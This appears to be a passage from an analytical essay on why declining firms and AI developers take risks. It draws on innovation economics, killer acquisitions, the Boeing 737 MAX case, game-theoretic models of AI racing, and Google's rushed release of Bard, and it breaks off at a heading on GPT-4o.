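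The bargaining games also removed most of the alternatives that real governments have. Players could not find an ally, rearm, or trade away the source of the shift in power. The conflict rates of 50 to 90 per cent therefore describe people without those alternatives, and are far too high as estimates for declining states in general.

For firms, the most important omission is the courts, since the players had no way to make a promise binding. McBride and Skaperdas list independent courts among the institutions that could enforce long-term agreements. A company that fears a rival can sign a licence or merger agreement and sue if the rival breaks it, which no state can do with the same confidence. However, competition law prohibits many agreements between rivals, so two companies that would both prefer to slow down may still be unable to promise each other to do so.

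## Firms that expect to lose their market position

A company that dominates a market can lose it to a rival's new product within a few years, and its managers often see this coming. One well-known economic argument implies that such a company will spend less than a newcomer on research into the new product, and another implies that it will spend more. Only the second argument assumes that the company has a rival to fear, so comparing the two gives a rough idea of how much a preventive motive could be worth to a firm.

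### What an incumbent gains from inventing

Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, compared a monopolist that nobody can challenge with an inventor in a competitive industry. The monopolist gains only the increase over its existing profits, while the inventor, who has no monopoly profits to lose, gains everything the invention earns. Economists call this the replacement effect.

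Suppose a product costs $60 to make. Nobody buys it at $100, and each dollar off the price adds a million sales over the product's lifetime. A monopolist maximizes its profit by charging $80, which sells 20 million units and earns it $400 million. A new process then cuts the cost to $40. The monopolist would now charge $70, sell 30 million units and make a profit of $900 million, so the process is worth $500 million to it. An outsider who owned the process could charge just under $60, too little for the monopolist to make money with the old process. The outsider would sell 40 million units and make a profit of about $800 million, all of it new income.

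In *Preemptive Patenting and the Persistence of Monopoly* (1982), Richard Gilbert and David Newbery model a monopolist and an outside firm competing for a patent, which goes to whichever spends more on research. If the monopolist loses, it earns nothing.

| If the monopolist does not get the process | Worth to the monopolist | Worth to the outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody competes with it (Arrow) | 900 − 400 = $500 million | $800 million |
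| The outsider gets it (Gilbert and Newbery) | 900 − 0 = $900 million | $800 million |

The monopolist outbids the outsider in the second case. It would spend $500 million for the ordinary gain from a better process and another $400 million to avoid losing its present profits, for a total of $900 million. It wins the bidding because one company controlling the market earns more than two competitors would earn together. This advantage disappears if the invention makes the old process irrelevant. If the new cost were $10, either company would earn about $2 billion from the process, so both would bid the same.

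In Gilbert and Newbery's model, the highest spender is certain to get the patent, so the monopolist is not gambling. Reinganum (1984), in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly*, made success uncertain and found that the incumbent spends less than its challenger. The incumbent keeps earning its old profits until one of them succeeds, so it has less reason to hurry. Gilbert (2006), in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, a survey of this research, accepts her result for inventions that make the old technology obsolete. But he says it is easy to construct examples in which the incumbent invests at more than twice the challenger's rate if the old product remains a close substitute.

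Theory therefore cannot settle which effect is larger. Igami (2017) estimated both in *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* for makers of hard disk drives between 1981 and 1998. Established makers had strong reasons to preempt their rivals and could innovate at lower cost than newcomers, but they still innovated less. Their reluctance to compete with their own products explained at least 57 per cent of the gap. This is good evidence that a firm can have a strong preventive motive and still not act on it.

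Evidence also suggests that some incumbents act to keep rivals out. *Appropriability, Preemption, and Firm Performance* (Ceccagnoli, 2009) studied companies that patent substitutes for existing technologies before a competitor can. The practice raised the returns to research most for companies that had market power or faced a threat of entry, which is consistent with Gilbert and Newbery's argument. But companies can have other reasons to patent widely, such as having patents to trade in a later dispute.

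### Buying a rival's project to close it

An incumbent can also buy the invention before anyone has finished it. If the new process in the example still needed $600 million of development, the monopolist would not finish it, because it would gain only $500 million. The outsider would finish it for a net profit of $200 million, and the monopolist would then lose its $400 million. If the monopolist instead buys the project for $300 million and closes it, both companies do better than if the outsider had finished it, and customers still pay $80.

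Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2021), in *Killer Acquisitions*, looked for such purchases among more than 16,000 drug projects started by over 4,000 companies. They counted a project as overlapping if it had the same therapeutic class and mechanism as one of the buyer's own drugs. Before the purchase, overlapping projects progressed at about the same rate as others. Afterwards, they were 23.4 per cent less likely to show continued development than projects bought by companies with no overlap. The drop was concentrated where the buyer faced few competing drugs and its own patent had years left to run, because a new rival would have reduced its profits most there.

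Cunningham and colleagues estimated how common these purchases are by comparing yearly development rates, which were 13.4 per cent for overlapping purchases and 17.5 per cent for the rest. They assumed that some overlapping purchases were meant purely to close the project and that the others were ordinary. The first group would have to be 23.4 per cent of overlapping purchases to produce that gap. Since 22.7 per cent of acquired projects overlapped, that is 5.3 per cent of all acquisitions, or about 46 a year. Using projects that nobody acquired as the comparison raises the estimate to 7.4 per cent, or 63 a year.

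Other explanations fit the data less well. The result also holds for targets with only one drug, so it does not depend on buyers choosing the best of several projects. Only 22 per cent of the inventors moved to the buyer, which makes it less likely that buyers wanted the scientists. Buyers also paid no less for overlapping projects, so they were not buying failing projects at a discount.

The buyers' intent is harder to show. A company may buy a project in good faith and then drop it because the new drug would mostly take sales from the company's existing products. Two findings make a deliberate strategy more likely. Companies were almost four times as likely to buy a project that overlapped with their own products as one that did not. Overlapping deals also clustered just below the value at which American law requires the parties to notify the competition authorities, while other deals did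 not.

Questcor's drug Acthar, which treats a rare form of seizure in infants, had a monopoly among drugs of its kind in the United States. In 2013 Questcor bought the American rights to Synacthen, a synthetic competitor, and did not develop it. The Federal Trade Commission accused Questcor of thwarting a "nascent challenge" to its monopoly, and in 2017 Questcor's parent company agreed to pay $100 million to settle the case.

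Buccirossi, Marrazzo and colleagues (2024) did a similar study for the European Commission, *Ex-post evaluation*, which covered licences and research agreements as well as takeovers. They had enough information on 3,193 pharmaceutical deals made between 2014 and 2018. In 240 of these, the parties had competing projects by a narrow definition. A project ended for no clear technical or safety reason after 89 of those 240 deals, or just under 3 per cent of the 3,193. They conclude that public information is rarely enough to tell whether a buyer meant to remove a competitor, and that investigators would need the company's internal papers. Historians of 1914 have the same difficulty in establishing motives, but competition authorities can often demand the papers within a few years.

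### Companies that miss their targets

The economic models assume that managers maximise expected profit. Richard Cyert and James March, in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), assumed instead that managers compare results with a target based on the past performance of their own company and of similar ones. When results fall below the target, managers look for a remedy until results recover. They look first at solutions close to what the company already does, so a shortfall may lead to nothing bolder than a revised product.

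Edward Bowman reported in 1980 that in most industries the more profitable companies also had steadier profits. This was surprising because investors normally expect higher returns for taking more risk. One explanation he considered was that companies in trouble take more risk, as prospect theory would predict for people facing a loss. But the pattern can also arise by chance. A company that earns 10 per cent in each of four years and loses 10 per cent in the fifth has an average return of 6 per cent and uneven profits, even if it took no more risk than a luckier competitor.

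James March and Zur Shapira argued that managers' willingness to take risks depends on whether they are focused on reaching a target or on survival. Managers who are a little below target focus on reaching it and accept more risk as the gap grows. If the company nearly runs out of money, they may focus on survival instead and become more cautious. On this view, a company takes the most risk when it is losing ground but still has resources to lose, which is also when the bargaining models predict that a declining state will be most dangerous.

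Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981) predicted the opposite, an effect they called threat rigidity. They argued that people and organisations under threat take in less information, concentrate control at the top and fall back on familiar routines. Amabile and Conti (1999) found some support for this at a large technology company, where conditions for creative work worsened during job cuts and partly recovered afterwards. A rigid response can still be risky, because a company may ruin itself by sticking to a product that customers are abandoning. DeBode and Mazzei (2025) reviewed four decades of work on the theory in *Old Habits Die Hard* and still asked researchers to clarify which threats produce rigidity.

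Later studies have not clearly favoured one view. *Understanding heterogeneity in the performance feedback-response relationship* (Verver, van Zelst and colleagues, 2018) combined the results of 154 studies and found stronger evidence that companies look for solutions after a shortfall than that they change what they do. A 2019 version of the analysis, *Understanding Heterogeneity in the Performance Feedback*, covers 156 studies and gives average effects between −0.106 and 0.055. If these are read as correlations, even the largest would account for only about 1 per cent of the differences between companies. *Organizational responses to performance feedback* (Kotiloglu, Chen and Lechler, 2021) analysed 113 studies and also found that results vary with the kind of action and the circumstances.

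One problem is that researchers have often treated change and risk as the same thing, as Kacperczyk, Beckman and Moliterno (2015) point out. A company can change with little risk by copying a proven practice, or take more risk by borrowing heavily to expand what it already does. For the preventive motive, a bigger problem is that these studies mostly measure results that have already fallen short. A company with excellent results may expect to lose its market, and one with poor results may expect to recover. The weak average effects are therefore limited evidence about firms that forecast a decline.

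### Boeing and the 737 MAX

When Airbus announced the A320neo on 1 December 2010, Boeing had more than 2,000 outstanding orders for its 737, which competes with the Airbus A320 on short and medium routes. The neo was an A320 with new engines that would burn about 15 per cent less fuel. In February 2011 Boeing's chief executive, Jim McNerney, said the company was leaning towards building an entirely new aircraft for around the end of the decade, and he expected customers to wait for it.

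By the end of June 2011, Airbus had about 1,000 orders and commitments for the A320neo. The New York Times later reported that the head of American Airlines had telephoned Boeing's chief executive, Jim McNerney, that spring to say that a large Airbus order was coming. American had bought only from Boeing for more than a decade. On 20 July it announced that it would buy 260 aircraft from Airbus and 200 from Boeing. The Boeing order included 100 737s with new engines, a version that Boeing's board did not approve until 30 August.

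An all-new aircraft might have taken Boeing a decade, and an updated 737 about six years. The difference mattered because airlines keep their aircraft for many years and train pilots and stock parts to suit them, so a customer that left for Airbus in 2011 might not have come back for a generation. Levy's hypotheses imply a strong preventive motive here, because the expected loss was large, rapid and lasting.

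The 737 was hard to update. It dates from the 1960s and sits low to the ground, which left little room under the wings for larger engines. Boeing mounted them further forward and higher, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was pointing steeply up. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without any action by the pilots. In the version that entered service in 2017, a false reading from a single sensor could set it off.

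On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor repeatedly activated MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The pilots lost control, and all 189 people on board died. Indonesian investigators also found faults in Lion Air's maintenance and in the crew's response. On 10 March 2019 the same software brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight, killing 157. Regulators around the world then grounded the aircraft, and the American grounding lasted 20 months.

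An investigation by the US House transportation committee, published in September 2020, found that competition with the A320neo had put Boeing under great financial pressure to cut costs and keep to its schedule. Boeing had also promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training to move from the older 737. Notes of a 2013 meeting show employees worrying that describing MCAS as a new function could lead to more certification work and training. An engineer later complained that managers had rejected a system for cross-checking airspeed data because of its cost and its possible effect on training. In a 2016 company survey of employees who did certification work on behalf of the regulator, 39 per cent of respondents reported possible undue pressure.

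### Fear of Airbus or ordinary cost-cutting

The decision to launch the 737 MAX comes close to meeting the four tests. Boeing's leaders could see an identifiable rival, Airbus, winning orders, but their alarming forecast came late, since McNerney had still expected customers to wait in February. The American Airlines order evidently affected the decision, because Boeing sold the aircraft before its board had agreed to build it. The company had seriously considered an all-new design before giving it up. Without the Airbus A320neo, it would probably not have launched an updated 737 that summer.

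Boeing had another reason to prefer an update, though, because its most recent all-new aircraft, the 787, was about three years late and billions of dollars over budget. A cheap revision of a proven design would have appealed to the board even if Airbus had been weaker. The decision also fits both Cyert and March's claim that managers look first near what they already do and the threat-rigidity claim that they fall back on the familiar, so it cannot help us choose between those two theories.

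Fear of losing the market is a good explanation of why Boeing built the MAX, but a much weaker one of later design decisions such as MCAS's reliance on one sensor. Boeing would have wanted to avoid simulator training even if it had expected to keep its customers, because airlines will pay more for an aircraft that their pilots can fly without such training. It had kept earlier versions of the 737 similar partly for this reason. Competition made avoiding the training more valuable, since A320 pilots could move to the neo with little extra training, but the records mostly show managers worrying about costs and dates.

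It is also doubtful whether anyone at Boeing knowingly accepted a risk to passengers in order to move faster. In 2011, updating the 737 probably looked safer than building a new aircraft, both commercially and technically. The danger came from many later decisions, in which engineers misjudged how pilots would react and managers resisted costly changes. Japan's leaders in 1941, by contrast, discussed the chance of disaster before they chose war.

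The weaknesses in the MAX had more to do with what Boeing examined and disclosed than with its release date. Boeing told the New York Times in 2019 that a development programme lasting several years could hardly be called rushed, and six years is a normal time for a major update. The MAX is a convincing case of rushed deployment if Boeing would have tested MCAS more thoroughly without a rival. The committee's findings on financial pressure make that likely, but nobody can check what Boeing would have done.

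### How firms differ from states

A rising company can often avoid the commitment problem by selling the asset that would make it stronger. In the patent example, an outsider with the finished process could sell it to the monopolist for any price between $800 million and $900 million, and both would gain. Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, showed that if companies can sell patents, the incumbent no longer outspends a more efficient newcomer to keep it out. The newcomer wins the patent race, and the two can then make a deal that a court will enforce.

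Some competitive advantages are hard to sell even when courts can enforce contracts. Arrow noted that a buyer cannot judge what information is worth until he has seen it, and by then he has it without paying. Patents solve only part of this problem, because skilled employees can leave and rivals can learn from a product once it is on sale. Two companies may therefore fail to agree on a price for a new technology even though both would prefer a deal to a race.

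Competition law deliberately prevents other deals, because agreements that keep companies from competing usually cost their customers money, unlike peace agreements between states, which usually benefit citizens too. In the example, customers would pay $70 if the monopolist bought the finished process, but less than $60 if the outsider kept it. In 2009 the Federal Trade Commission challenged Thoratec's attempt to buy its most serious potential competitor for $282 million. Thoratec, which had a monopoly in a type of heart pump, dropped the deal. According to Gilbert, American authorities cited harm to innovation in 41 of the 109 mergers they challenged between 2000 and 2003.

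Owners of a declining company can also leave the market by selling the business and investing the money elsewhere, an option governments don't have. Decline should therefore frighten owners less than heads of state. But managers usually make the company's decisions, and the option to leave reassures them less because they may lose their jobs and reputations when the company closes.

Many owners have even less reason to fear a rival because they hold shares in hundreds of companies. An investor who owns part of both Boeing and Airbus loses little when an airline switches from one to the other. But diversified owners also have less reason to restrain a gamble. Arrow explained that because shareholders can spread their risk across many companies, a risky project is worth doing if its expected return is high enough. Shareholders may therefore care less than managers about losing a market but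 be more willing to risk the company to keep it.

Limited liability gives shareholders more reason to gamble, because they cannot lose more than they invested. Suppose a company has $90 million and owes its lenders $100 million. If it closes now, the owners get nothing. A gamble that is equally likely to leave it with $140 million or $20 million loses $10 million on average, but gives the owners an even chance of keeping $40 million. The managers March and Shapira describe become cautious when the company is close to failure, but its owners have a financial incentive to gamble.

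The same rule can leave outsiders to pay for an accident, which matters for any company whose products can harm many people at once, including AI companies that release powerful models early. Boeing survived the grounding, which by January 2020 it expected to cost more than $18 billion. A smaller manufacturer would probably have gone bankrupt and left airlines and the victims' families with much of the bill.

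## How competition between AI developers differs: models of speed against safety

An AI developer that fears being overtaken usually speeds up, which doesn't stop its rival from doing the same. Both may then take more risks and end up in the same relative position as before.

An accident could also harm everyone, including the winner. The 737 MAX crashes did not harm Boeing's rival Airbus, but if a very capable AI system escaped its developer's control, the harm might spread beyond that company's customers and its country. Most models of AI competition therefore assume a shared disaster that leaves every competitor with nothing.

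The American atomic bomb project faced a similar choice. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues showed that this was improbable, but some worried about it until the first test in July 1945. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, attribute the decision to continue partly to American uncertainty about Germany's progress. They quote Albert Einstein as later saying that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known the Germans would fail. That uncertainty explains the start of the project better than the test, because Germany had surrendered two months before the test.

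Leads in AI are hard to measure. The German general staff could count Russian divisions and miles of railway, but an AI developer sees only the models its rivals have released and has to guess what they are using internally. Rivals can also copy each other quickly, and people disagree about how much being first is worth. A lead might bring a few months of extra sales or a decisive strategic advantage, which is an advantage so large that no rival or coalition could resist its holder.

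### A race between two teams

Much of the later work builds on *Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013; journal version 2016). In their model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI works without causing a disaster. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins.

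Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If another team succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ.

1. If the leader chooses safety level s and the laggard lets it win, the laggard can expect s(1 − e).
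2. To win, the laggard has to cut its own safety level to just below s − Δ. Winning is then worth just under s − Δ to it.
3. The laggard gains nothing by overtaking if s − Δ is no larger than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.
4. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses s = Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ/e is more than 1.

The leader's safety level is therefore its lead divided by the enmity, capped at 1. With an enmity of 0.8, a lead of 0.2 gives a safety level of 0.25 and a lead of 0.6 gives 0.75. If the leader with a lead of 0.2 chose a safety level of 0.5, the laggard would overtake, because it could expect a payoff of nearly 0.30 from overtaking and only 0.10 from letting the leader win. If the enmity fell to 0.2, the same leader could be completely safe.

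### Why more information can raise the risk

Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that know only their own capability, and teams that do not know even that. The table shows the results of their formulas for two teams with an enmity of 0.8. Each team's capability is a random number between zero and an upper limit. A higher limit makes skill more important relative to cutting corners on safety.

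| What each team knows | Chance of disaster if the limit is 1 | Chance of disaster if the limit is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 38% | 0% |
| Only its own | 63% | 27% |
| Both teams' | 59% | 35% |

In both columns, the risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capabilities nor each other's. A team that does not know where it stands cannot tell whether cutting precautions would change the result, so it has less reason to try. Once teams know their own capabilities, the weak ones take more risks. If they also know each other's, a leader with a close rival has to cut its precautions, but one that is far ahead does not. Whether it is more dangerous for teams to know only their own capabilities or each other's as well depends on the enmity between them and on how much skill matters.

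These results assume that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck through a measure called decisiveness, which is how reliably the better performance wins. When luck matters a lot, cutting corners gains a team little, and both teams stay careful. In their main illustration, knowing both teams' capabilities is more dangerous than knowing only one's own when decisiveness is above about 6. At that level, a team with a performance lead of 0.5 would win about 95 per cent of the time. When decisiveness is lower, the benefit of discovering a wide capability gap outweighs the danger of discovering a narrow one.

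Emery-Xu and colleagues expect developers to be more careful early on, when nobody knows which research will succeed. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists still published important results on fission. By 1942 the Americans could forecast fairly accurately when they would have a bomb, and they had become secretive and hurried. But the United States had entered the war in December 1941, which could by itself explain the change.

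Emery-Xu and colleagues also describe how badly a government can misjudge a hidden lead. In 1957 the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles and would have hundreds as early as 1959. When the Americans discovered their mistake in 1961, they had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. Fear of being behind may well have started the American build-up, but it cannot explain all of it, because the United States kept building after 1961 and had more than a thousand missiles by 1965.

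### Adding an expected decline

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, capabilities are fixed and each team chooses its level of precaution once. A team cuts its precautions when a rival is close, but no team expects a rival to catch up over time. The model therefore can't include a preventive motive, which requires a choice between acting now and acting later.

Suppose a developer could deploy a new system today, with an 80 per cent chance that it is safe. More testing would raise this to 95 per cent, but there is a 40 per cent chance that a rival would deploy first. The rival's system would have a 90 per cent chance of being safe. As before, the developer's own success is worth 1 and a disaster is worth 0.

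Deploying now is worth 0.80. If the developer waits, it has a 60 per cent chance of still being first, which adds 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57 to the value of waiting. The rival succeeds with probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, and how this affects the value of waiting depends on how the developer regards a rival's success.

- If a rival's success is worth nothing to it, waiting is worth 0.57 and the developer rushes.
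- If a rival's success is worth 0.7, waiting is worth 0.57 + 0.36 × 0.7 = 0.822 and the developer waits.

Rushing and waiting are equally good when the developer values a rival's success at about 0.64. If the developer were certain to keep its lead, waiting would be worth 0.95 and it would have no reason to rush, so the expected loss of position is the only reason for haste in this example. The choice depends on the developer's forecast as well as its hostility to its rival. A developer that values a rival's success at 0.7 will still rush if it thinks the chance of losing its lead is above about 47 per cent.

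A bystander who does not care which company wins would want the developer to wait in either case, because deploying now carries a 20 per cent chance of disaster and waiting carries a 7 per cent chance, including the risk from the rival's system.

Distrust can make a well-meaning developer rush too. If it thinks the rival's system has only a 0.5 probability of being safe, waiting is worth at most 0.77, even if it values the rival's success as much as its own. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) likewise notes that an actor may deploy a risky technology early to prevent a rival from deploying it recklessly. This argument is easy to abuse, because each developer may trust its own precautions more than it should, and if two developers reason this way, both will rush.

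The example also assumes that the first deployment decides the outcome. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, show that companies may hold back to learn from a rival's experiment. They find that a first-mover advantage can cause premature deployment, particularly if the companies use similar technology, but that the chance to learn without experimenting themselves can delay entry longer than is best for the companies jointly. Learning from others' mistakes is a good reason to wait if an accident would hurt only one company's customers, but not if the first accident would be a catastrophe for everyone.

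### When the models predict restraint

Developers would have less reason to rush if they could agree to go slowly together. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organisation RAND, ask when two countries would agree to this. Each country either develops AGI (artificial general intelligence) at a baseline pace or accelerates by giving less attention to risk. Reaching AGI first is worth A, and coming second is worth B. A country at the baseline pace has a probability x, below one half, of beating one that accelerates. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger.

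Accelerating against a careful rival raises a country's chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x. It is therefore the better choice whatever the rival does if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

If A is 100, B is 40 and x is 0.3, the left side is 12. With a cost of 5, each country gets 70 if both are careful, but could get 77 by accelerating alone. So both accelerate, and each gets 65. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting although both would gain from cooperating. With a cost of 20, accelerating alone yields only 62, so two careful countries have no reason to accelerate.

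Even then, a country has reason to stay careful only if it trusts its rival to do the same. If it expects the rival to accelerate, it gets 50 by accelerating too and only 38 by staying careful. This is partly because the danger in the model is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. If a second country accelerating added enough to the danger, a country might prefer to stay careful even when its rival accelerated.

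Abraham and colleagues then let the countries earn returns from ordinary AI in the years before AGI arrives. Suppose acceleration costs 10, slightly less than the 12 needed to deter it, and each country sticks to one pace throughout. If AGI has a 5 per cent chance of arriving in any period, mutual restraint holds if careful development earns about 0.1 more per period than accelerating. If the chance is 50 per cent, careful development has to earn 2 more. Restraint therefore becomes harder as AGI gets closer. It may be hard from the start, since faster development often brings better products sooner.

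Countries can also make restraint conditional by agreeing to be careful until one of them is caught accelerating. This works only if they can detect cheating and value later returns enough to give up the gains from cheating.

Root (2026) reaches a more pessimistic result in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also for RAND. Root starts with a one-time game between the United States and China, in which cooperation would bring the most economic growth but each side does best by sabotaging the other. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated play or the possibility of a first strike worsens the outcome. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root adds shared risks that accumulate, such as misuse or loss of control. The two RAND studies disagree about whether repetition helps, but both find that restraint is more likely if the two governments see a large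 common danger.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the prisoner's dilemma model, arguing that racing makes the other side more likely to race and that the gains from winning may be smaller than supporters of racing assume. In Abraham and colleagues' terms, A and B may be closer together than governments think. Sarah Kreps argues in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that faster development could make relations between the great powers more stable.

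Companies might slow down without any agreement. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their speed at any time while safety knowledge improves at a steady rate. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of what is known to be safe, both risk a disaster that would end their profits. The firms race when the danger is low, but keep pace with safety knowledge when it is high enough, because a firm that raced would be risking its own future profits. In between, either behavior can persist, depending largely on what each firm expects the other to do.

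In this model, information about a rival's progress generally helps firms keep their agreement. The longer a firm can hide its progress, the larger the lead it can build before its rival reacts, and the more it is tempted to cheat. Armstrong and colleagues reach a different result because their teams choose only once. Learning that a rival is close can cause panic in a single contest, but in a long one, information about progress also lets each side check that the other is keeping its word.

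*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to measure how much of AI developers' haste comes from rivalry. In the model, three AI companies race through the most dangerous period of development in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If arriving early did not help a company win the commercial prize, they would take 55 months and the chance would fall to 12 per cent. A rule binding all three to the pace that is best for them jointly would lengthen the period to 69 months and lower the chance to 6 per cent.

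These figures are much less solid than they look, because the 18 months and the 75 per cent come from another group's scenario, and Gan chose the strength of the competition so that the companies would race that fast. The share of the extra danger due to competition for the prize also falls from 91 to 39 per cent if he first removes the other cause, which is each company's neglect of the harm it does to its rivals. The calculation usefully shows that the two causes multiply each other, but it does not separate the fear of losing a lead from the hope of gaining one, so we cannot use it to judge how strong the preventive motive is.

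### Whether safety always costs speed

Almost all these models assume that taking care slows a developer down. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) assumes that building AGI without regard for safety is faster and easier than building it safely. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and find that when the same resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed.

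The assumption is plausible for testing before a release, which takes time, and for research that occupies scarce engineers and chips. It is less plausible for work that also makes a system useful. In *AI arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of Armstrong and colleagues' model, a commenter pointed out that teams may need some safety for their systems to be effective in the real world. A company can hardly sell an assistant that ignores instructions, for example. However, this gives developers much less reason to look for rare or hidden failures than to fix the ones customers notice.

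Safety work can also take resources away from serving customers rather than from speed. In Gan's model, companies divide their computing power between customers, safety and more capable models. When he raises the share for safety from 5 to 25 per cent, the companies also raise the share for more capable models, from 50 to 75 per cent, and stop serving customers. The chance of catastrophe falls only to 54 per cent. Real companies would resist dropping their customers because they need the income, which Gan leaves out of his companies' goals.

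Stafford and colleagues find a similar effect, in which making a technology safer tempts states to deploy a more powerful version of it, sometimes cancelling the safety benefit entirely. This is less likely when states are very hostile to each other, because they are already willing to deploy risky versions and a safety improvement changes their behaviour less.

### Whether there is a finish line

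Developers have a strong reason to rush if the winner of a race takes everything. Arbel and Tokson argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026) that the competition between the United States and China is not winner-takes-all. OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024 and kept its methods secret. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which could do much the same. Once competitors saw that the approach worked, they knew where to put their effort. Companies can also train a model on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic has reported that three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models.

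Leads in some other technologies have lasted for decades. Arbel and Tokson mention stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips, which depend on huge investments and on skills that engineers cannot easily write down. A lead in AI that rests on access to chips may therefore last longer than one that rests on a clever method.

Quick copying weakens the preventive motive because a developer that can catch up within months loses less when a rival goes first, but it also strengthens the motive by making it more likely that a rival will be ready first. In the deploy-or-wait example, suppose copying doubles the chance of losing the lead, to 80 per cent. If a rival's success is still worth 0.7 to the developer, waiting is worth 0.694 and the developer rushes. If copying also raises that value to 0.9, waiting is worth 0.838 and the developer waits.

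The best argument that a lead would last is that AI may soon improve itself, so that a small advantage grows. Arbel and Tokson doubt this, because returns to research usually diminish and because the leader would still need chips and electricity, and China is adding a great deal to its electricity supply. Even if they are right about how long a lead would last, a short one could be decisive if its holder used it to disable a rival. Arbel and Tokson reply that this would be a war of domination, and a moral and political catastrophe. That is a good reason for a government not to attempt it, but a rival may still fear such an attack and so have a preventive motive.

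### Whether the leader or the laggard takes more risk

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the lagging team is more reckless than the leader. In the example above, the laggard's safety level is only 0.05 when the leader's is 0.25. This does no harm because the laggard is certain to lose. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' version, luck can decide the winner, so the laggard sometimes wins and its low safety level can do harm.

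The model of Stafford and colleagues is closer to a real preventive choice because its two states gain knowledge over time and decide in each period whether to deploy or wait. A laggard that is far behind, or only moderately hostile, does not use the risky technology unless it catches up. A very hostile laggard that is close enough to have a chance cuts corners on safety to win, and the shared danger falls if it catches up. This pattern resembles March and Shapira's account of managers who miss their targets.

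A leader also has a reason to take risks, because it could lose its lead. In the mixed case that Fudenberg and Koh describe, the firm that is behind races to catch up, while the leader may pause and let it. The leader accepts this relative decline only if both firms can expect to go slowly together afterwards and safety knowledge is not already too far behind. Otherwise it prefers to keep racing, even at the risk of disaster.

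*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) provides the only direct experimental evidence here. Players competed in pairs for at least five rounds. A safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved the player one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate payoff, but added to the risk of losing out after winning or drawing the race. In a planned comparison, players did not take significantly fewer unsafe steps when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent. Players' general attitudes to risk also did not predict their choices.

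Players who were behind chose the unsafe option more often than players who were ahead. This supports the idea that falling behind leads to risk-taking, but only weakly, because the comparison was unplanned and its statistical significance depended on which other factors the analysis included. The pattern also reversed for players who had just made an unsafe choice. A more robust finding was that players tended to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so, which could reflect fear of being overtaken or simple retaliation. An unsafe choice in the experiment endangered only the player who made it, so the results do not show how people behave when a gamble could also ruin their rivals and everyone else.

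## What AI developers have done when they feared falling behind

When OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, Google already had a comparable chatbot, LaMDA, but had kept it from the public. According to CNBC, Google executives told staff in December that the company had more reputation to lose than a start-up if a chatbot gave wrong answers. Google also risked losing profits, because people who get a direct answer have less reason to click on the advertisements beside search results. Arrow's replacement effect predicts this kind of caution in a company that has no rival to fear.

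Within weeks of ChatGPT's release, Google's managers declared a "code red", according to the New York Times, because they thought chatbots could displace the search engine that earned most of Google's income. In January 2023 the newspaper described an internal presentation containing a proposal for a "green lane" to speed up reviews of whether products were fair and ethical, and a plan to "recalibrate" how much risk Google accepted when releasing AI. Google replied that it was still testing its AI internally to make sure it was helpful and safe.

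Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February, the day before Microsoft presented a version of its Bing search engine that used OpenAI's technology. An advertisement for Bard contained a mistake about a space telescope, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Google opened Bard to the public in March. Bloomberg reported in April that an employee who tested Bard had called it "a pathological liar". It also reported that the head of the team reviewing Bard's risks had overruled colleagues who thought it was not ready. She answered that the decision was not hers alone, and that Google had approved only a limited experiment with extra safeguards.

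This is fairly good evidence of a preventive motive. Google's managers feared decline before they acted, the presentation proposed accepting more risk, and the company gave up the alternative of keeping its chatbot private, which it had done for more than a year. The main doubt is whether Google would have launched without that fear, once it saw how many people wanted a product like ChatGPT. It probably would have, but with less reason to loosen its reviews.

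### GPT-4o and the week of testing

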